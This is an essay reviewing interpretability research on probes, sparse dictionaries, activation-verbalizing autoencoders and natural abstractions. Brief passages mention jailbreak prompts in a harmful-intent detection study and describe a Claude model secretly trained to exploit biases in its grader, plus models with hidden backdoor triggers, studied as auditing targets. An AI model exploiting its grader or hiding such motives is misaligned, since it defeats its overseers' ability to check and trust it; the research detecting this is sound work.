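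Stability across networks is harder to measure because separately trained networks don't share axes. *PolyPythias* (2025) used probes for linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, to compare language models trained from different seeds. The representations remained similar across seeds, and smaller and larger models developed in much the same way during training.

Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes between models from different developers, using linear maps fitted between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts without any labels for truth or sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if chance is 0.5 and a model's own probe scored 0.97, a transferred probe that kept 85% would score 0.90.

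The mean difference kept 44–93% of its steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text. The probe results are still good evidence for the weaker claim about human concepts, because the maps could transfer a probe between the models only if the concept was readable along corresponding directions in both.

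### Probes against dictionary features

A dictionary feature that matches a human concept should detect that concept. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on harmful intent, where a user asks a model for help with something harmful. They expected dictionary features to do especially well on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

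They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the test prompts contained new "jailbreaks", instructions meant to bypass a model's safety training. Others contained harmful text in a harmless request, such as one to repeat the text in capital letters. On activations from Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new ones.

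No single dictionary feature could fit even the training prompts well. Probes that combined about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Further training the dictionaries on chat data closed about half the gap. The dictionaries had also lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones.

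The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, partly because of this result and partly because of other groups' disappointing results. But they did find the dictionaries useful for checking data. For example, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless prompts contained questions. Removing such clues from the data probably helped the linear probe too, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the dictionaries.

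Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. For each task they chose the classifier that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary types and then from a larger set that added classifiers built on dictionary features. A dictionary-feature classifier was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance was slightly lower with the larger set.

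They then made the tasks harder, with as few as two training examples, groups of very unequal size, or up to half the labels flipped at random. Dictionary features did not improve average performance in any of these conditions, and they often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs.

One of those failures shows how a feature can resemble a human concept without matching it. The best feature for detecting "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations. It responded to the English phrase but not to the French one. A natural abstraction of a living room shouldn't depend on the language, though the feature could still be a natural abstraction of English vocabulary.

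Kantamneni and colleagues also explain how weak baselines could make dictionaries look better. Dictionary classifiers that used only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. When the classifiers could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, that share rose to 19.6%. But an ordinary probe can also learn which tokens to use, and when the researchers added one to the ordinary methods, the share fell to 8.7%.

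Both studies above concern detection, whereas *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for steering, which means making a model's answers include a given concept. Its main result was that simple baselines, including the mean difference, outperform sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this result. When they chose and labelled features with a supervised procedure, dictionaries steered nearly as well as the benchmark's LoRA baseline, which trains a small set of extra weights. This suggests that the dictionaries already contained useful directions and that the problem was choosing among them. But the supervised procedure needs labels, so it gives up much of a dictionary's advantage.

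### Would a perfect dictionary beat a probe?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the DeepMind result is weaker evidence about dictionaries than it seems. Even a dictionary that split activations into human concepts with nothing missing might not produce better classifiers. In his view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that hypothesis could be false however good the dictionary is.

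A simple example supports him. Suppose a perfect dictionary has separate features for 20 equally common kinds of harmful request, such as fraud and weapons, and each harmful request activates exactly one of them at strength 1. If the features' directions are perpendicular, a linear probe can classify every request correctly by using the sum of those 20 directions, which gives 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one. A classifier limited to five features misses three quarters of the harmful requests and has an AUROC of about 0.63. The network has no single feature for harmful intent, even though a probe finds a single direction for it.

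The DeepMind team had considered this explanation, among others. One member replied to Marks that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a large one implies that the dictionary lacks the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the network's concepts or because the dictionary failed to find it. The difference hardly matters for detecting harmful intent, but it matters a great deal for natural abstractions, because the dictionary is at fault only in the second case.

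One reader suggested a third possibility, that the network might have its own concept of "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with the benchmark's labels. A probe trained on the labels would then predict them better than the network's own concept does, so the fairer test would be to predict the network's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. Wentworth claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, which counts against two natural concepts being so close together. But his claim could still hold if the benchmark's concept isn't natural, and it may not be, since it depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the labels.

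Kantamneni and colleagues found a dictionary feature for ungrammatical text that matched the concept better than a dataset's labels did. The dataset, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, contains many errors, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. On those sentences, the single feature did much better than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels. Overall, the feature and the probe were about equally accurate.

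Examples like this have led several researchers to recommend using dictionaries to discover concepts and probes to detect them afterwards. The DeepMind team found its question-mark problem by looking through features. To find it with a probe for question marks, they would have had to suspect the problem already. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults without a dictionary, by training a probe on the task and looking at which web text activated it most. Dictionaries may make discovery more convenient, but it isn't yet clear that they reveal much that simpler methods would miss.

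Marks sees a different use for dictionary features, in cases where researchers know which concept they want to control but have no data that isolates it. For example, if nearly all the nurses in a set of biographies are women, a classifier for occupation may rely on gender. A researcher who recognised the gender features in a dictionary could remove them without collecting biographies that separate gender from occupation. He concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well in the experiment he had in mind.

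### Several known concepts at once

Testing one concept at a time can't show whether a method separates that concept from others. *From Isolation to Entanglement*, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, used its artificial grammar to test four concepts together: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. It compared probes with several types of autoencoder on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and progressively increased the correlation between two of the concepts in the training sentences.

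Probes matched the labels considerably better than individual dictionary features did, until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9. Most dictionary features were informative about only one concept, and together they contained nearly all the information about all four. But each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier's performance usually kept improving until it used about ten of them.

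These results suggested that changing a concept's main feature would leave the other concepts alone. The researchers tested this by setting the feature to five times its highest normal activation and using probes on the model's final layer to see which concepts changed. They define selectivity as the change in the target concept divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. The table shows the averages when the two concepts were only weakly correlated:

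| Type of autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences between activations | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The other concepts have seven to nine values in total, so a push that changed every value equally would score 0.11–0.14. The features are therefore only somewhat selective. A score of 0.29 means the changes in the other concepts added up to more than three times the change in the target.

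The side effects arose because each feature affected several concepts by itself, not because features interfered with each other. When the researchers changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The study also cites Arad and colleagues, who found that the features that detect a concept in the input hardly overlap with those that control it in the output. Sadeghi and Becker's results on probing and steering suggest the same.

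Some of the side effects may be reasonable. The models learned from ordinary text, where fantasy stories are mostly in the past tense, so a push towards fantasy should perhaps make the past tense more likely. The pushes were also far stronger than anything the models normally encounter. A test that used gentler pushes and compared the side effects with the correlations in ordinary text would better show how separate these concepts are inside the network.

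### Putting activations into words

A probe can test for only one concept at a time, and a dictionary offers a fixed list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use ordinary language instead. Their method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study:

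- The verbalizer receives one activation, inserted into a prompt in place of a word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. It has just the layers up to the one that the activation came from.

The researchers train both models together. The reconstructor learns to reduce its error, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. They measure success by the fraction of variation explained:

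FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries that another language model had written of the text leading up to each activation. Training on these summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

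The verbalizer's word choice could have encoded information that only the reconstructor could decode. But paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the text.

Editing the descriptions can also change the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", descriptions of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in a description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's original activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though only about half the attempts worked and some of the lines were odd. They also changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions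 of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model chose odd numbers more often. This second test is better evidence that the descriptions captured something the model used, because the answer didn't have to contain either word.

### False details and true themes

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description included a source that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

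Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims harmed it more than deleting irrelevant ones. These differences were noisy, but they suggest one reason why false details persist. If an activation represents "Korean dynastic history" without specifying a source, naming any well-known source may help the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation. A description that names the wrong source for the text could therefore still be partly right about the activation.

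The share of false claims stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved, so better reconstruction doesn't by itself make the descriptions more truthful. Training aimed at truthfulness may help more. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a describer for Qwen3-4B to prefer better descriptions over worse ones, which raised its average score for the gist by 0.089 and its score for details by 0.070. The gains were consistent across five seeds.

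An unsupervised description might also reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers. AI agents that could read the descriptions discovered the underlying motive without access to the training data. Agents with a dictionary found features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

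The verbalizer in that test started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so some of its answer may have come from its own weights. But a verbalizer for a later layer named individual biases and never mentioned the grading system, so the descriptions depended at least partly on the activations. Probes and dictionaries can add much less information of their own, because they apply only simple operations to an activation.

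### How much of an activation fits into words?

An FVE of 0.6–0.8 doesn't mean that people can understand 60–80% of what a network represents, because the reconstructor is a language model with nearly the same training as the network. If a description quoted the original passage, the reconstructor could process the passage again and arrive at a similar activation, even though the description hadn't put the network's concepts into words. The descriptions do sometimes quote the passage. Their length limit prevents them from quoting all of it, but the last few sentences may matter most.

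Variation is also a poor measure of importance. In the DeepMind experiment, small losses in reconstruction removed information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions on questions with known answers. Scores generally improved with training, but some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test for Opus 4.6.

The result still supports the weaker claim about human concepts. Ordinary summaries written without access to the activations explained about a third of the variation, and readable descriptions eventually explained most of it. But the garbled runs show that reconstruction alone doesn't favour human language. Human terms are one workable code for activations, and the researchers chose it by starting from summaries. The match could also come from the model's training on human writing, as with any language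 model.

The remaining 20–40% could have several causes. The descriptions are short, and the FVE was still rising slowly with more training. A language model may also be unable to express some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that has a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

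## Does agreement or readability show that a feature is natural?

A dictionary feature can be readable or stable without satisfying either mediation or redundancy, and a natural latent has to satisfy both. Researchers can describe many features in plain English, and many features recur across seeds and networks, which makes them look less arbitrary. But in the animals and tools example, the feature "token 1 is 'dog'" has a clear description and fails both conditions.

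Readability could still be evidence that a feature is natural if features with no deeper structure behind them were rarely readable. The simplest check is to train dictionaries on networks that have learned nothing.

### Readable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared several versions of each model:

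- The ordinary trained model.
- Two copies with random weights, scaled to match the trained ones. One copy kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.
- The model as it was before its first training step.
- A control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word looked different every time.

For each version, they trained TopK dictionaries with 32 active features and 64 times as many features as activation dimensions. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 random features from each dictionary. To score a description, they showed the model passages with some tokens marked and asked it to judge from the description whether those tokens activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

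On Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The paper's 16 sample features for the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and the control's samples scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The smallest models showed a gap between trained and random weights, but it was narrower in larger models. Training the dictionaries on ten times as much text made little difference.

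The control suggests where the readability comes from. In the random models, a word still enters as the same vector each time, and random weights transform that vector without erasing it. Suppose an input is a sparse sum, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

The strengths stay the same even though the directions change, so a dictionary can still find features that follow the words. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which may create sparsity. In a toy experiment by Heap and colleagues, structureless noise became almost as easy to describe sparsely as truly sparse data once both had passed through a small random network. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or creating it matters more in transformers.

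### What the explanation scores miss

Interpretability researchers replied that the random models' features are readable because they are trivial. The samples in the paper support this. Features from the random models respond to a single word or fragment, such as "trainers", "papers", "tasks" or "Stark", and a language model can easily predict when such a feature will be active. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had also found many single-token features, such as "span" and "nature", in a dictionary trained on a one-layer model with random weights, but they couldn't make sense of the other features.

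Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is zero if the feature responds to only one token. Entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. The meaningless control features also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction. But only the trained models had features that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. One layer-16 feature responds to numbers, including those in European street addresses, and its description scored 0.957.

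The scores also have faults unrelated to random weights. One feature of the trained model was most active in names such as Kreep, Kreiger and Kregen. Its description was about prefixes starting with "Re" that often indicate repetition or renewal, which is wrong for these names, but it scored 0.961. Another feature responded to "Procter" in "Procter & Gamble". The language model described it as fragments of words, missing the company, and this poor description of a simple feature scored 0.713. The scores therefore don't reliably show whether a description is right or whether a feature is simple.

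Easy test passages can make an overly broad description look accurate. One feature from a random model responded to "small", but it was described as responding to adjectives of size. If half the test passages activate the feature and half are random, and one random passage in 25 contains some other adjective of size, this description would classify 98% of the passages correctly even though it is much too broad. Testing it on passages containing "tiny" and "large" would reveal the mistake.

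Heap and colleagues acknowledge that dictionaries for trained networks may still find more than those for random ones. They mention earlier work on chess, where dictionaries found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that language is a special case because rare words tend to have specific meanings, so even a dictionary that only tracks rare words will look meaningful. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight attacking two pieces at once need not be rare.

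### Controls that do separate trained from random networks

Stricter criteria do distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in small groups of a network's own dimensions, without a dictionary, and requires the words that activate a feature to have related meanings. In untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 candidates reached the required score, but 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. An unsupervised search of the three untrained models found only one feature, which grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

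The geometry of a dictionary can also differ between trained and randomly initialised networks. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures how unevenly a dictionary's directions spread over the activation space. For a randomly initialised copy of the language model SmolLM2-135M, the measure stayed within 0.7% of its minimum at all ten layers studied. For the trained model, it was higher at each of those layers. The dictionaries were trained with the same recipe, so the difference must come from the network, though this result covers only one pair of models.

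Gerasimov and colleagues found that seed stability also separates them in GPT-2. Stability is therefore better evidence than readability that a feature reflects something the network learned, although that could still be a quirk of the network.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A different control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B in four ways: with ordinary training, with the decoder frozen at random directions, with the encoder frozen at random directions, and with each decoder direction kept at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

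The partly frozen dictionaries did nearly as well as ordinary ones. Their descriptions scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries and 0.50 for chance. They were also about as good at changing one fact about a place, such as its country, while leaving other facts alone (0.73 against 0.72).

This is less surprising than it sounds, because a description is about when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was free to learn. The decoder wasn't very random either. A minimum cosine of 0.8 with its starting point lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that starting point. Without training, the nearest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.1. But two dictionaries trained this way from different seeds could learn the same target and end up with directions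 whose cosine is just 0.36. The dictionaries would be equally readable, yet a stability test would find almost nothing in common between them.

Training clearly mattered in the harder test, which used fully frozen dictionaries. With 160 active features, an ordinary JumpReLU dictionary explained 85% of the variation, compared with 58% for one with a frozen decoder and 60% for one with a frozen encoder. Only about 30% of the features with frozen encoders had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

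Even freezing the decoder completely barely changed scores on one standard benchmark, which measures how accurately the single best feature detects a concept, such as a profession or a language. In one comparison, ordinary and frozen dictionaries both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

Learned features do better than random ones on some harder tasks. Yang and colleagues found that their learned dictionary beat a random one at pairing theorems across formal languages. Both dictionaries had 131,072 features and about the same average number of active ones. The comparison slightly favoured the learned dictionary, because 11% of the random features were never active in the sample used to set their threshold.

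### Are activations really sums of sparse features?

Dictionaries often explain more than 90% of the variation in activations. One interpretability researcher used K-means clustering to test whether this shows that activations are sums of a few features. K-means sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with the average of its group. It is like a dictionary with only one feature active at a time, so it can't represent an activation as a combination of features.

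On Pythia-70M, clustering with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72–87% of the variation, about as much as the simplest sparse autoencoders and less than the better ones. The researcher had first reported up to 90%, but corrected the figure after readers couldn't reproduce it. One reader repeated the comparison on GPT-2, where clustering explained about 87% and a dictionary with 32 active features explained about 95%, leaving less than half as much unexplained. The researcher concluded that the corrected result is evidence neither for nor against sparse features.

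That seems right. Explained variation can't show that activations are combinations when a method without combinations achieves most of the same score. The researcher also reported that clustering explained 70–85% of the variation in random data, though nobody had checked the code. If the random data had been spread evenly over Pythia's 512 dimensions, 16,000 clusters could have explained only about 4% of the variation. So either the figure came from a bug, or the random data varied mostly along a few directions, which made it easy to cluster.

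Real activations do have such directions. In one of Delisle and Tan's training variants for GPT-2, the dictionary averaged 0.05 active features per token, so it was inactive on nearly all tokens. It still explained 95% of the total variation, but none of the variation outside the dominant direction. Their standard dictionary explained 99.3% of the total and 85% of the variation outside that direction.

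A dictionary can explain much of the variation in data known to be sparse and still have the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues built activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at once. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67% of the variation but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of dictionary explained 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

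A better test of whether activations are combinations would use combinations that were absent from training. If ten yes-or-no properties vary independently, ten features can describe all 1,024 combinations, including new ones. Clustering needs a separate cluster for each combination and has none for those absent from training. The result would favour sparse features over clusters if dictionaries still outperformed clustering on familiar text and did so by a wider margin on new combinations.

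### Agreement between learners with the same data

When networks agree on a feature, that feature is not a quirk of any one of them, but they may agree only because their training data, tasks and designs are similar.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) develops this objection for brains as well as networks. "Umwelt" is a biology term for the part of the world that an animal can sense and that matters to it. A bee's includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red. The hypothesis is that two systems represent things alike to the extent that they face similar constraints, such as their senses, goals, surroundings and energy supply. For an artificial network, the constraints are mainly its data, design and training objective.

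According to the rival Platonic Representation Hypothesis, differences between systems are mostly errors that better training would remove. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic and useful. Migratory birds sense magnetic fields, and hunting animals often see more sharply than their prey. Image networks tend to recognise objects by texture, while people rely on shape. A network for dog breeds has no better or worse a model of the world than one for tumours.

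They also argue that researchers have compared systems from only a small part of the space of possible minds. People took the photographs, chose the categories and designed the networks, partly by copying the visual system. Agreement among these networks may show only that they form one cluster in that space. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) acknowledges that networks may resemble brains because both face similar tasks and data.

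The Umwelt hypothesis allows for universal features. Vision, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, so very different animals may all represent obstacles. A single case of agreement therefore can't easily refute the hypothesis. But it predicts that even highly capable systems should agree less as their constraints diverge, and researchers can test that by changing the data, design and objective one at a time. The success of shared dictionaries on a hybrid model suggests that the transformer design doesn't fully explain the agreement. All of those models learned to predict human text, so the results provide much less evidence about the effects of data and objective.

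A pair of untrained networks would also be a useful baseline. Two untrained transformers can both have a feature for the word "small", and those features would be active at exactly the same places in a text. Matching features by when they are active would count this as agreement, even though neither network has learned anything.

### Limits of universality

In an essay, a writer with a background in theoretical physics makes a related case against the natural abstraction hypothesis. The writer accepts the theorems about natural latents, but disputes that reality generally contains such variables and that any capable mind would find them. The writer argues that web pages, Wikipedia and photograph collections are all samples of one human internet, so they don't count as independent environments. Even scientific data comes from instruments that people built after using their theories to decide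 what to measure. Networks trained on these data would converge on the human-scale world as people record it, while networks trained on simulations of quantum mechanics or the growth of galaxies might converge on something else.

The essay also challenges Wentworth's favourite example, the gas. Entropy depends on how a physicist divides a continuous range of molecular states into cells. Temperature has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of light both have a temperature. Physical theories for different scales often don't turn smoothly into each other, so a learner might end up with a patchwork of models instead of a unified set of concepts.

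One reader of the essay thought shared data couldn't be the full explanation, and described an informal experiment with two models of the same design. The first memorised its training texts, reaching 97% accuracy, but nothing it learned carried over to new material. The second had too much text to memorise and reached only 43%, but it sorted unseen novels into coherent groups. If that result is reliable, whether a learner finds reusable concepts depends on how much it has to compress its training data as well as on what the data contains.

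### The same observables

Defenders of natural latents can accept much of this. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same observables, so it doesn't imply that a bee should have a concept of red. Wentworth claims that if two minds both model some part of the world and that part has a natural latent, they will share a concept. Systematic differences between species count against the view that all minds converge on one representation, but they are compatible with this narrower claim.

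This definition also accommodates the point about temperature, because a natural latent can have several microscopic bases. Redundancy requires each observable to reveal the latent variable, but the method of inferring it can differ. If a box contains hot gas and radiation at equilibrium, an observer can estimate the temperature from the speeds of the molecules or from the spectrum of the light. The point about dividing up states is harder to dismiss, because someone still has to choose the observables and how precisely to round the result.

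However, this reply makes agreement between language models weaker evidence about the world. If the hypothesis concerns learners with the same observables, and the observables are human texts, then convergence shows at most that the texts have natural latents. For example, a reader can tell from either half of a magazine's profile of Capricorns which star sign it is about. The sign is therefore highly redundant across the text, which makes it a good candidate for a natural latent of astrology columns, and any good language model should learn it. But if the observables are people's jobs, health and friendships, a person's sign can't be inferred from any of them, so it is a very poor candidate for a natural latent of people.

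Shared human data isn't a problem for the weaker claim that researchers can find human concepts inside networks. A developer who wants to find a language model's concept of honesty may not care whether that concept comes from the structure of the world or from human writing. The distinction matters once a network learns mainly from something other than human writing, because it may no longer contain the human concepts.

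### When disagreement hides a natural latent

Unstable features also don't show that a natural latent is absent. If each run divides the circle of weekdays differently, individual features may not reappear, but each run's features together still determine the day. Unstable features partly share reproducible subspaces, as we would expect if this were common, though there are other possible explanations.

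To detect such a case, a researcher could check whether matched small groups of features from two dictionaries predict each other better than random groups of the same size and frequency do. The groups must be small because two complete dictionaries that rebuild the same activations always predict each other fairly well. The scores of one can be used to rebuild the activation, which then gives the scores of the other. Even if the matched groups do predict each other better, the variable they share might be an internal quirk, so the researcher would still have to test mediation and redundancy on the text.

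### Four cases

A feature can therefore be stable, natural, both or neither. The examples in the table are only plausible candidates, because nobody has measured both conditions for any of them. "Natural" here includes features that are one part of a natural latent.

| Does the feature reappear? | Is it natural? | Possible example | Evidence that would identify the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Text in Korean | Separate parts of a document each reveal it, and networks with other designs learn it too |
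| Yes | No | The recurring features for Gemma 2 2B's dominant direction | Changing the subject of the text hardly affects them |
| No | Yes | Days of the week, if each run divides the circle differently | Small groups from different runs predict each other, and the text reveals the day in several places |
| No | No | One word in a network with random weights | The rest of the text doesn't reveal it, and training the network isn't necessary to produce it |

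Retraining the dictionary separates the top two rows from the bottom two, but can't distinguish the cases within each pair. To do that, researchers need to compare what can be inferred from different parts of the text. They should measure this on the words rather than the activations, because attention can copy a quirk from one activation to the next and make it look redundant.

A network with random weights is the right control for features that come from word identity alone. Random dictionaries test whether a score depends on learned directions, provided each control changes only one thing. Li built control dictionaries for the image network DINOv2 by keeping the training recipe and replacing the decoder with random directions. But at one layer the control had 929 active features per token and the ordinary dictionary had 552, so a researcher has to check that a difference in sparsity doesn't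 explain the result.

Neither control can separate the structure of the world from the habits of human writers. Separating them would require networks trained on data that people did little to select, such as continuous recordings from weather stations or the seabed. Comparing their features with a language model's would be difficult, because the two networks couldn't process the same inputs. Researchers would need paired data, such as sensor readings alongside written weather reports, and the people who wrote the reports would again have chosen what to mention.
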